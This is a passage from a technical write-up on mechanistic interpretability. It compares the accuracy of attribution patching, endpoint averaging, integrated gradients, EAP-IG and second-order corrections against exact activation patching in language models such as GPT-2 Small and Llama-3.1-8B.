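One could separate the two by putting the source value into the base run and taking the gradient there. But this requires a separate forward pass for each component, and that pass already gives the exact effect of the patch. The source run's gradient is attractive because one backward pass covers every component.

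### Saturation

Nanda calls the flat-region problem saturation. His examples include GELU's negative tail, attention weights close to 0 or 1, and the log-probability of a token the model is already confident about. The gradient misses the effect of a patch that leaves a saturated region and overestimates the effect of a patch that enters one. Reversing the patch swaps the two errors, as with the neuron above.

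The metric alone can cause saturation. Suppose only two tokens have non-negligible probability, and a patch lowers the correct token's lead in logits from 3 to −1. Its log-probability falls by 1.26. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the lead is one minus the correct token's probability, which is 0.047 on the clean run and 0.73 on the corrupted run. The clean gradient therefore predicts a fall of 0.19 and the corrupted gradient a fall of 2.92. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids this problem.

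Hanna and colleagues report what may be a case of saturation inside GPT-2 Small. They built circuits for subject-verb agreement, using prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", from the connections with the largest estimated effects. With clean-run gradients, the circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 connections. One reason was that the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer got a low score, although the task requires it and it scored highly under exact patching. A flat slope at the clean run would explain the low score, but so would opposing effects that cancel in the gradient.

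Syed and colleagues found the opposite error. They patched corrupted values into the clean run, regressed the exact effects on the estimates, and got a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The true effect depends on the average gradient along the patch, so this would happen if the metric were steep at the clean run and flatter towards the corrupted values. If the gradient fell at a steady rate, it would have to drop to about 6% of its clean value to produce this slope. However, random errors in the estimates also flatten a fitted line, and a few extreme connections can strongly affect it.

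### Averaging the endpoints or using the midpoint

Averaging the gradients from the two ends is an obvious compromise. Another is to take one gradient halfway between the base and source values. To compare them, hold everything else in the base run fixed and write the slope of the metric at a fraction t of the way along the patch as

s(t) = s₀ + s₁t + ½s₂t².

Here s₀ is the ordinary attribution-patching estimate, s₁ is the curvature δᵀHδ at the base value, and s₂ is the third derivative along the patch, which we treat as constant. The true effect is the average of s(t) from t = 0 to t = 1:

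- True effect: s₀ + s₁/2 + s₂/6
- Average of the two ends: s₀ + s₁/2 + s₂/4
- Midpoint: s₀ + s₁/2 + s₂/8

If the metric is quadratic along the patch, s₂ is zero and both formulas are exact, because the slope changes linearly and its average equals both its midpoint value and the average of its two endpoint values. Otherwise, the error (true effect minus estimate) is −s₂/12 for the endpoint average and +s₂/24 for the midpoint, which is half as large and has the opposite sign. Both errors grow with the cube of the patch's size.

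The table compares the estimates for three patches to a GELU neuron and one to an attention score. In the last row, a key starts with an attention weight of 0.01 and the patch raises its score by 10.

| Patch | True change | Base gradient | Source gradient | Endpoint average | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, z from 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| GELU, z from −3 to 2 | 1.96 | −0.06 | 5.43 | 2.68 | 0.66 |
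| GELU, z from −4 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 5.42 | 2.71 | −0.64 |
| Attention weight, from 0.01 to 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2.40 |

The errors in the first row fit the formulas. The base gradient is off by 41%, but the endpoint average is 6% too small and the midpoint estimate 3% too large. In the second row, the average is 37% too large and the midpoint estimate is a third of the true change. The midpoint estimate has the larger error here because the third derivative varies so much over this distance. In the third row, the midpoint falls at z = −1.5, where GELU slopes slightly downward, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

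The attention weight is saturated at both the clean and corrupted runs, so all of the change happens between them. Averaging the gradients at the two ends misses 93% of that change, while the gradient at the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, gives more than twice the true change. For patches this large, neither estimate describes the whole path, which is the reason for averaging gradients over more points.

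Like a gradient at the patched value, the midpoint gradient takes a forward and a backward pass for each component, which is more compute than patching the component exactly. The endpoint average saves compute only if the second gradient comes from the source run, and then the quadratic argument no longer applies to a single patch. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the average gives A an effect of −0.5, which is wrong for both experiments.

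Still, −0.5 for A and −0.5 for B add up to −1, the exact effect of corrupting both. The same holds for any metric that is quadratic in a set of activations that don't depend on one another. Moving them together follows a straight path between the two runs, so the quadratic argument applies to the total. The endpoint average is therefore better suited to dividing up a joint effect than to estimating the effect of a single patch.

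### When the two streams have different lengths

A normalization layer's gradient shrinks as the norm of the residual stream grows, so the clean and corrupted runs can give different estimates even if the rest of the network is linear. If the corrupted stream's norm is 10% larger than the clean one's, the gradient at the corrupted run gives a 9% smaller estimate for the same small patch at right angles to both streams.

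The difference is larger when the patch replaces the whole stream. Consider the final normalization layer at the last position, where no other activation affects the metric, so the source run's gradient is the same as the gradient at the patched value. Let M and M′ be the base and source metrics, leaving out the constant from the LayerNorm bias as before. Let θ be the angle between the streams and r the length of the source stream divided by that of the base stream. The base gradient gives the same estimate as in the earlier section on normalization, and the source gradient follows from the same Jacobian:

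- base gradient: r·(M′ − M·cos θ),
- source gradient: (M′·cos θ − M)/r.

A longer source stream increases the first estimate and shrinks the second, so the ratio between them changes with r². The table shows examples for θ = 60°.

| r | Metric | True effect | Base gradient | Source gradient | Endpoint average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to −3 | −6 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 3 to 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |
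| 2 | 3 to −3 | −6 | −9 | −2.25 | −5.63 |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the streams have equal lengths, the endpoint average is the true effect times cos²(θ/2), or 75% of it here. It therefore has the correct sign in the second row, where the base gradient gives the wrong one. The midpoint gives the true effect divided by cos(θ/2), which is 15% too large. If the lengths differ, the average no longer has a fixed relation to the true effect. In the last row, the two endpoint estimates cancel, so their average is zero.

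### KL divergence has no slope at the base run

Some researchers measure a patch's effect by how much it changes the model's whole output distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Hanna and colleagues note that it suits any task, because it doesn't require choosing correct and incorrect answers. But if we measure the divergence from the base run's output, attribution patching estimates an effect of zero for every component.

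Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where a smooth function has zero gradient. Its derivative with respect to a token's logit is q − p, where p is the token's probability in the base run and q is its current probability. Without a patch, q equals p for every token, so the backward pass starts from zeros and every gradient it computes is zero. This hides every component, not just some as saturation does, and it happens whether the base run is clean or corrupted.

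For example, suppose the base run gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and a patch reduces the difference between their logits by 1. The divergence rises to 0.059, but the first-order estimate is 0 using the gradient at the base run and 0.132 using the gradient at the patched value. Averaging the two gives 0.066, which is 13% too large, because the divergence is nearly quadratic close to its minimum.

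Hanna and colleagues point out the zero gradient and avoid it by running the model on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the gradient isn't zero. A simpler solution is to still measure the divergence from the clean output but take the gradient at the corrupted run. Attribution patching then estimates which clean values bring the output closer to the clean one.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar loss. It scales down an adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model, and measures the KL divergence from the output with the adapter at full strength. In the main analysis, which averages seven gradients, attribution similarity differs by 0.26. With one gradient, the difference is 0.06 and the 95% interval includes zero. The drop could be due to a weak gradient close to full strength or to ordinary curvature.

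### Which endpoint works better in language models?

There appears to be no published experiment that compares the errors of clean-run and corrupted-run estimates, each against exact patches in its own direction.

The closest test of this question is by Hanna and colleagues, following a suggestion from Nanda. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, they compared circuits found with the clean gradient to circuits found with the average of the clean and corrupted gradients. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains after corrupting every connection outside the circuit. The circuits found with the average were clearly more faithful. *SAGE* (2024), a framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders, uses the same average because clean gradients can be zero.

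This is good evidence for using both runs to find circuits, but weak evidence about the error of a single patch. Faithfulness depends on corrupting many connections at once, and the endpoint average has an advantage for such joint effects even when the clean gradient is exact for each connection. The test also did not include the corrupted gradient alone, so the improvement could come from that gradient rather than from averaging.

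The indirect-object task with a name swap is poorly suited to comparing gradients taken at the clean and corrupted runs. Nanda observes that the two prompts are symmetric because the model does the same computation on both with the names exchanged. If every prompt appears in both roles and the metric is a logit difference, the two directions contain the same patches and must have the same average error. A useful comparison would need a corruption that removes the behaviour, such as replacing the repeated name with a third one. It would also need exact patches in both directions.

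## How much do gradients averaged over several steps help?

Averaging the gradients at the two ends of a patch fails if the metric bends only in between, as it did for the saturated attention weight. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points along the patch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the method in 2017 to measure how much each part of a model's input contributes to a prediction, and interpretability researchers later applied it to internal activations.

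### Why the average gradient gives the exact effect

As in the derivation of the exact error, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes the true effect of patching one component equal to the integral of the metric's slope along the straight line from a to a + δ. Since δ is the same at every point, it comes out of the integral:

Δ = [∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt]·δ.

The expression in brackets is the average gradient along the patch. Attribution patching replaces it with the gradient at t = 0. Integrated gradients replaces it with the average of T gradients:

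Δ ≈ (1/T) Σₖ ∇M(a + tₖδ)·δ.

If the metric is smooth and the points are evenly spaced, the error goes to zero as T increases, however large the patch is. Adding terms to a Taylor series doesn't guarantee this, since the series can diverge for a large patch.

For the GELU neuron that moves from z = −3 to z = 2, we can split the patch into five equal parts and take the slope in the middle of each, at z = −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The slopes are −0.038, −0.127, 0.133, 0.867 and 1.127, which average 0.392. Multiplying the average by δ = 5 gives an estimated change of 1.962, and the true change is 1.959. The estimate from the single gradient at the base value was −0.06.

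This example is slightly favorable because GELU's slopes at z and −z add up to 1, so the errors between −2 and 2 cancel. For the patch from −4 to 1, five midpoints are still accurate to about 1%, giving 0.832 against a true 0.841. For the attention weight that rises from 0.01 to 0.996, the estimate is 0.988 against a true change of 0.986.

### Endpoints or midpoints?

The estimate depends a lot on where in each part the gradient is taken. The options are the midpoint, the end nearer the base value, and the end nearer the source value. The table compares these three rules for the patch from −3 to 2, where the true change is 1.959.

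| Number of gradients | Base ends | Source ends | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | 5.43 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 1.962 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.959 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.10 | 1.959 |

Let s(t) be the slope of the metric along the patch, as before. For many steps, the errors (true effect minus estimate) are approximately

- base ends: [s(1) − s(0)]/(2T),
- source ends: −[s(1) − s(0)]/(2T),
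- midpoints: [s′(1) − s′(0)]/(24T²).

Doubling the number of gradients halves the error of either endpoint rule but divides the midpoint error by four. For this neuron, an endpoint rule needs about 140 gradients to get within 1% of the true change, while five midpoint gradients give an estimate within 0.2%. Averaging the two endpoint estimates takes only one extra gradient and also gives an error that shrinks as 1/T². The midpoint formula assumes that the slope changes smoothly, but a ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so its midpoint error can shrink as slowly as 1/T.

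### One head at a time

The exact result above applies only if a single component moves, so each component needs its own forward and backward passes. Zhang and Wang calculate that for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task.

Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ten-step integrated gradients takes about 30 times as much compute as the exact patches it estimates. It is therefore useful for checking the theory but not for saving compute.

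Zhang and Wang ran this check on smaller models, in nine combinations of model and task. The table shows the top-5 error for attention heads, first with ten gradients and then with one.

| Model | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% (from 18.1%) | 33.0% (from 44.1%) | – |
| Pythia-410M | 17.3% (from 22.3%) | 24.6% (from 35.7%) | 63.9% (from 68.7%) |
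| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2% (from 14.8%) | – | 32.0% (from 41.6%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% (from 16.5%) | – | 40.6% (from 51.7%) |

Three of the four indirect-object results fit the theory, but the other results are hard to explain. If the metric were quadratic along each patch, averaging the gradients at the start of each of ten steps from the base activation would cut the error to a tenth. Pythia-410M's error on factual completion would then fall from 68.7% to about 7%, but it fell only to 63.9%. On the indirect-object task, the same model's error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, although more steps should eventually bring it to zero.

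Zhang and Wang don't explain why so much error remains. The metric may change so abruptly along some patches that even 35 points are too few to capture the change. Or the estimates and the exact patches may measure slightly different interventions, for example because the positions patched differ. The second explanation seems more likely for factual completion, because a multi-step second-order method, which approximates the same integral differently, has almost the same error in all three models tested (for example, 40.7% against 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B). Two good approximations of the same integral would agree with each other even if the reference value were wrong.

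If there is such a mismatch, much of plain attribution patching's 68.7% error on this task isn't Taylor error. Running the check with several hundred midpoints on a few heads would show whether the mismatch exists.

### Sharing passes between components

To save compute, the practical methods change many activations in the same pass. Most of them build on edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores a connection from component u to component v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input. Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients to get EAP-IG. This method blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. The model computes all other activations from the blended embeddings.

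According to Hanna and colleagues, two other projects average gradients differently. In their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, Marks and colleagues blend the activations of one sublayer at a time, such as an MLP or a block of attention heads. Each sublayer contains thousands of sparse autoencoder features, which all share the same passes because none feeds into another. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit software blends the outputs of all components at once.

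| Method | What moves together | Passes for 10 steps in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for single heads | One head | 10,240 |
| Sparse feature circuits | One sublayer | At least 320 |
| EAP-IG | The token embeddings | 10 |
| AutoCircuit | Every component's output | 10 |

(A pass here means one forward and one backward pass on one prompt.)

AutoCircuit moves deeper components further toward their corrupted outputs than the intended fraction. It blends each component's current output with its corrupted output, but changes to earlier components have already partly corrupted the current output. For example, if those changes have moved a component's output halfway to its corrupted value, blending it equally with that value puts it three quarters of the way there.

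Zhang and Wang describe EAP-IG as mixing the clean and corrupted values of every source activation in the same proportion. But in Hanna and colleagues' definition, only the embeddings move in a straight line between those values.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses another path. It studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. The steered and unsteered runs have the same prompt and therefore the same token embeddings, so the paper instead blends their hidden states at the layer where steering starts, in ten steps. Each step corresponds to steering with a smaller multiple of the vector, which a researcher might actually do, whereas a blend of two token embeddings usually matches no real token.

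EAP-IG also needs the two prompts to line up token by token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that plain EAP has the same requirement.

### What moving everything together estimates

A method that moves many components at once doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component, even with infinitely many steps. To see why, suppose that the metric is quadratic and that none of the components feeds into another. Let gᵢ be the base gradient for component i, δᵢ its activation difference, and Hᵢⱼ the block of second derivatives for components i and j. The exact effect of patching component i alone is

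gᵢ·δᵢ + ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ.

If every component moves at the same rate, averaging the gradient for component i gives

gᵢ·δᵢ + ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The last term contains half of component i's interaction with every other component, so in a layer of 1,000 features each score includes 999 interaction terms. Like the endpoint averages, the scores add up to the exact joint effect. But any one score can estimate the single-patch effect less accurately than plain attribution patching, which omits only the component's own curvature term.

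The "Nobel Peace" circuit needs both A and B, so its metric is AB. A circuit in which either one is enough has the metric A + B − AB. In both circuits, A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | True effect of corrupting A alone | One clean gradient | Average with A and B moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −½ |

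The joint average gives A the same score in both circuits, although corrupting A alone destroys the answer in the first and has no effect in the second. A single gradient gives the exact effect of corrupting A alone in both circuits, because each metric is linear in A. But the joint average correctly shows that A matters when B may also be corrupted, while the single gradient scores both A and B zero in the second circuit.

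EAP-IG also has a problem because activations inside the model don't generally move in a straight line when the embeddings do. Suppose one activation is t² when the embeddings are a fraction t of the way along, and the metric is the square of that activation. Both go from 0 to 1. The gradient of the metric with respect to the activation is 2t², which averages 2/3, so the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. More steps don't help either, because EAP-IG gives every blend the same weight, while the exact integral gives more weight to the stretches where the activation changes quickly.

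### Sampling rules in EAP-IG

Papers that use EAP-IG also differ in which endpoint they include when averaging gradients. Hanna and colleagues include the clean input but not the fully corrupted one, so with one step their method is the same as plain EAP. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes the corrupted input but not the clean one, so with one step it uses only the gradient at the corrupted input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise notes that one-step EAP-IG differs from EAP in a benchmark implementation, because EAP takes its gradient at the original input.

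With the same number of steps, the two rules differ by the change in slope between the endpoints divided by the number of steps. In the GELU example, five steps give 1.40 with one rule and 2.50 with the other. Papers can therefore report different scores for the same connection under the same method name. Using midpoints would reduce the sampling error without extra compute, but it would not reduce the error from interactions.

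### Early results on circuits

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested the faithfulness of five-step EAP-IG circuits on the same six GPT-2 Small tasks as the endpoint average. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six tasks, but the size of the gain varied:

- **Indirect object:** both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patches quickly passed 80%.
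- **Gender bias in pronouns:** both methods were slightly worse than exact patching, and only for circuits of up to 500 connections.
- **Greater-Than:** EAP-IG recovered about 10 percentage points more than EAP for small circuits.
- **Countries from capitals:** EAP-IG recovered at least 20 points more at every circuit size.
- **Subject-verb agreement and word categories:** the gaps were large.

The gains didn't come from consistently smaller errors. When Hanna and colleagues compared both sets of scores with exact patches, any difference between EAP-IG's error and EAP's was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had the higher linear correlation with the exact effects on every task (always above 0.8), but its overall ranking of the connections was worse, and it generally did better only among the top 50 or so. This is what one would expect from a method that gets a few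 crucial connections right while adding interactions to all the scores.

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks, and every number they tried above two gave similarly faithful circuits. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%. Hanna and colleagues suggest that finding the circuits may not require an accurate integral, or that two matched prompts are close enough together for a few steps to suffice. The first explanation fits their error measurements better.

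Taking gradients at extra points between the clean and corrupted runs also added little. Averaging just the clean and corrupted gradients did as well as five-step EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. It also did better than two-step EAP-IG, which uses two gradients as well, but takes them at the clean input and an equal blend of the clean and corrupted inputs. Much of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP therefore seems to come from using information from both runs rather than from following the path between them.

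Neither of the two activation-based variants did better than EAP-IG. The method of Marks and colleagues performed about as well but took more compute, and AutoCircuit's did worse on every task except the indirect-object one. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two clearly differed.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *MIB*, the benchmark on which Edin and colleagues tested GIM. They used up to four models per task, took five steps for integrated gradients, and tested circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections. At each size they computed faithfulness, which is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully corrupted model and 1 if it has the same logit difference as the intact model.

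The table compares, on two metrics, a single gradient (EAP) with EAP-IG and with the version that blends activations layer by layer. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, for circuits built from the connections with the highest signed scores, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, for circuits built from the connections whose scores have the largest absolute values, and lower is better.

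| Task and model | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: activations | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2-2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
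| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
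| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 rows. It has little advantage on CMD, where it is better in four rows, worse in three and tied with EAP in four. Blending activations layer by layer takes more compute but has a lower CPR than plain EAP in four rows.

A high CPR doesn't always mean that a circuit describes the model well. Gemma-2-2B's CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task means that the circuit's logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes, was about three times the intact model's. This can happen if the circuit keeps connections that support the right answer and drops those that oppose it. CMD penalises such a gap between circuit and model. Edin and colleagues object that CMD also penalises a method for correctly finding connections that oppose the answer, because including them lowers the circuit's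 performance.

Like GIM, EAP-IG has a higher CPR than exact patching on both Qwen2.5-0.5B tasks. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's low scores. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and testing each connection separately may not predict what happens when many are corrupted together. In a model they trained with a known circuit, exact patching separated the circuit's connections from the rest less well than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Interactions between connections seem unlikely to explain such a poor result alone, so the small number of examples may have contributed.

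When Zhang and Wang reran EAP and EAP-IG on six of these combinations, EAP-IG again had the higher CPR on all six. Its CMD was better for GPT-2 and Qwen but worse on all three Gemma tasks, although Mueller and colleagues had found an improvement on two of those three. The CMD for EAP on Qwen's indirect-object task was 0.15 in one paper and 0.04 in the other, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods probably mean little.

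The extra compute is modest. On 100 examples in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang measured 1.6 seconds for EAP and 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG.

### Choosing a different path

Most of EAP-IG's steps can still fall in flat regions, where the gradient carries little information. *EAP-GP* (2025) adapts the path to avoid these regions instead of following a straight line. This helps most with very small circuits. On the task with the largest gap between EAP and EAP-IG, circuits that kept 0.8% of the connections had a faithfulness of 44.0% with EAP, 74.9% with EAP-IG and 83.5% with EAP-GP. With 3.2% of the connections, the figures were 87.1%, 92.0% and 94.2%. On another task, EAP-IG beat EAP-GP by less than half a percentage point for all but the smallest circuits.

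When a single component changes and everything else is fixed, every smooth path from a to a + δ gives the same exact integral, provided each gradient is multiplied by the step actually taken. A better path can then reduce only the sampling error. When several components change, the total is still independent of the path, but each component's share isn't. In the circuit that needs both A and B, moving A first and then B gives A the whole effect of −1 and B nothing. An adaptive path can therefore change which connections get credit as well as reduce the sampling error.

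### How stable are the resulting circuits?

Even an accurate integral depends on the prompts used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) studies how much circuits found with EAP-IG vary between runs. It reports the circuit error, which measures how badly a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and the overlap between pairs of circuits (the number of parts they share divided by the number in at least one of them).

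| Task and model | Mean circuit error | Standard deviation relative to the mean | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 4% | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.17 | 5% | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.16 | 8% | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.18 | 10% | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.01 | 40% | 0.89 |

GPT-2's 40% is high because the standard deviation is divided by a very small mean. The standard deviation itself is about 0.005, lower than in any of the Llama rows. The first row is more worrying because two circuits share only 64% of their combined parts on average, even though the circuit error hardly changes between runs. Different sets of connections can evidently reproduce the behaviour about equally well, so a stable circuit error doesn't show that the method has found a unique circuit.

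The study also compares plain EAP with exact patching of connections on each input of GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task. EAP's scores were generally smaller than the exact effects but varied more between inputs, relative to their size. Syed, Rager and Conmy's regression had instead suggested that EAP's estimates were about twice the true effects. Both results can be true if EAP underestimates most connections but greatly overestimates a few, because those few would dominate a regression.

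## Does adding a second-order term help?

Integrated gradients accounts for changes in slope by running the model at several points along the patch. A second-order correction uses only the base run, measuring how fast the slope changes there and adding the term ½δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang propose this correction as a scalable alternative to integrated gradients. It usually makes the estimates more accurate, but calculating it properly for single components takes more compute than patching them exactly.

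### Getting the curvature from a second backward pass

The Hessian H is often too large to compute in full. For one position of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, it has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. But the correction needs only the single number δᵀHδ, which takes two backward passes:

1. Run the model on the base prompt, then run a backward pass to get the gradient g = ∇M(a). Keep a record of the operations in both passes.
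2. Compute g·δ, treating δ as a constant. This is the first-order estimate.
3. Run a second backward pass from g·δ to the activation a. The result is Hδ, the Hessian-vector product (HVP).
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

Step 3 works because g itself depends on a. The derivative of g·δ with respect to aᵢ is

Σⱼ (∂gⱼ/∂aᵢ)δⱼ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ,

which is entry i of Hδ.

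For example, suppose an activation has two entries, the metric is M(x, y) = x²y, and the patch moves the activation from (1, 2) to (2, 3). The gradient g is (2xy, x²), or (4, 1) at the base value. Since δ is (1, 1), the first-order estimate is 5. As a function of x and y, g·δ is 2xy + x², and its derivatives at the base value are 6 and 2. Their dot product with δ is 8. The correction is half of this, or 4, so the new estimate is 9. The true effect is 12 − 2 = 10.

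In the three models that Zhang and Wang timed, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

### When the correction makes the estimate worse

The correction removes the quadratic part of the error and leaves the remainder Φ. This works well for a GELU neuron that moves from z = 0 to z = 1, where the first-order estimate is 0.50, the corrected estimate is 0.90, and the true change is 0.84.

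A second-order term makes the estimate worse for the neuron that moves from z = −3 to z = 2. GELU's second derivative at −3 is −0.031, so the correction is ½ × (−0.031) × 5² = −0.39. This changes the estimate from −0.06 to −0.45, although the true change is 1.96. The curvature at −3 does not reflect the bend near zero, where the neuron switches on.

A correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues prove this rule for corrections to average effects, but the algebra is the same for a single estimate. The correction for head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small satisfies the rule, since it adds 0.230 to an estimate that is 0.591 too low. This moves the head from 27th to 12th place, and the estimated top 15 then contains the same heads as the true top 15. The head is still ranked too low, since its true rank is in the top ten.

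### Correcting in several steps

For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the patch into K equal steps and apply a quadratic correction to each. Let aₖ = a + (k/K)δ be the activation after k steps. The estimate is

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with k from 0 to K − 1.

Each step has length ‖δ‖/K, so its remainder is at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6. Adding K of these gives the bound

|error| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

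The bound is 25 times smaller with five steps than with one. It requires L₃ to limit how much the Hessian changes between any two points on the patch. Zhang and Wang's condition is weaker because it compares each point only with the base value.

The table applies the method to the neuron that moves from −3 to 2, where the true change is 1.959. Each step takes two backward passes, so the last column shows integrated gradients with the same number of passes, with each gradient taken at the midpoint of its interval.

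| Backward passes | Steps | Multi-step correction | Midpoint gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.45 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.13 | 1.965 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.974 | 1.959 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.962 | 1.959 |

Splitting the patch into steps fixes the failure, but midpoint gradients are more accurate in every row. For a smooth metric and many steps, the error of the multi-step correction is about [s′(1) − s′(0)]/(6K²), where s is the slope along the patch. Using 2K midpoint gradients takes the same number of backward passes and gives an error of about [s′(1) − s′(0)]/(96K²), which is 16 times smaller.

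The curvature terms also add little that ordinary gradients don't provide. Over many steps, they sum to roughly [s(1) − s(0)]/(2K), where s(0) and s(1) are the slopes at the two ends. One extra gradient at the source value is enough to compute this. In the example, five steps plus that gradient give 1.951 with six backward passes, which is closer than the five-step correction gets with ten.

### Corrected errors in language models

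The table shows Zhang and Wang's top-5 errors for attention heads, with the same models, prompts and exact patches as for the uncorrected estimates.

| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
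| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
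| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On the indirect-object task, five steps remove 60% to 84% of the error in four of the five models. On factual completion, they remove only 6% to 23%.

A single correction more than doubles the error for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the only case where it makes the error worse. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that exceed the radius of convergence, and report that adding a third-order term also fails badly. The increase must be concentrated in a few important heads. On the same task, the correction reduced the median error from 13.3% to 8.5% when they corrupted activations by resampling and from 9.4% to 4.7% when they set them to zero.

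One correction reduces median errors much more than top-5 errors. For attention heads, it lowers the median error from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The next table gives the medians for other component types.

| Component | Model | First-order | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
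| MLP layer output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
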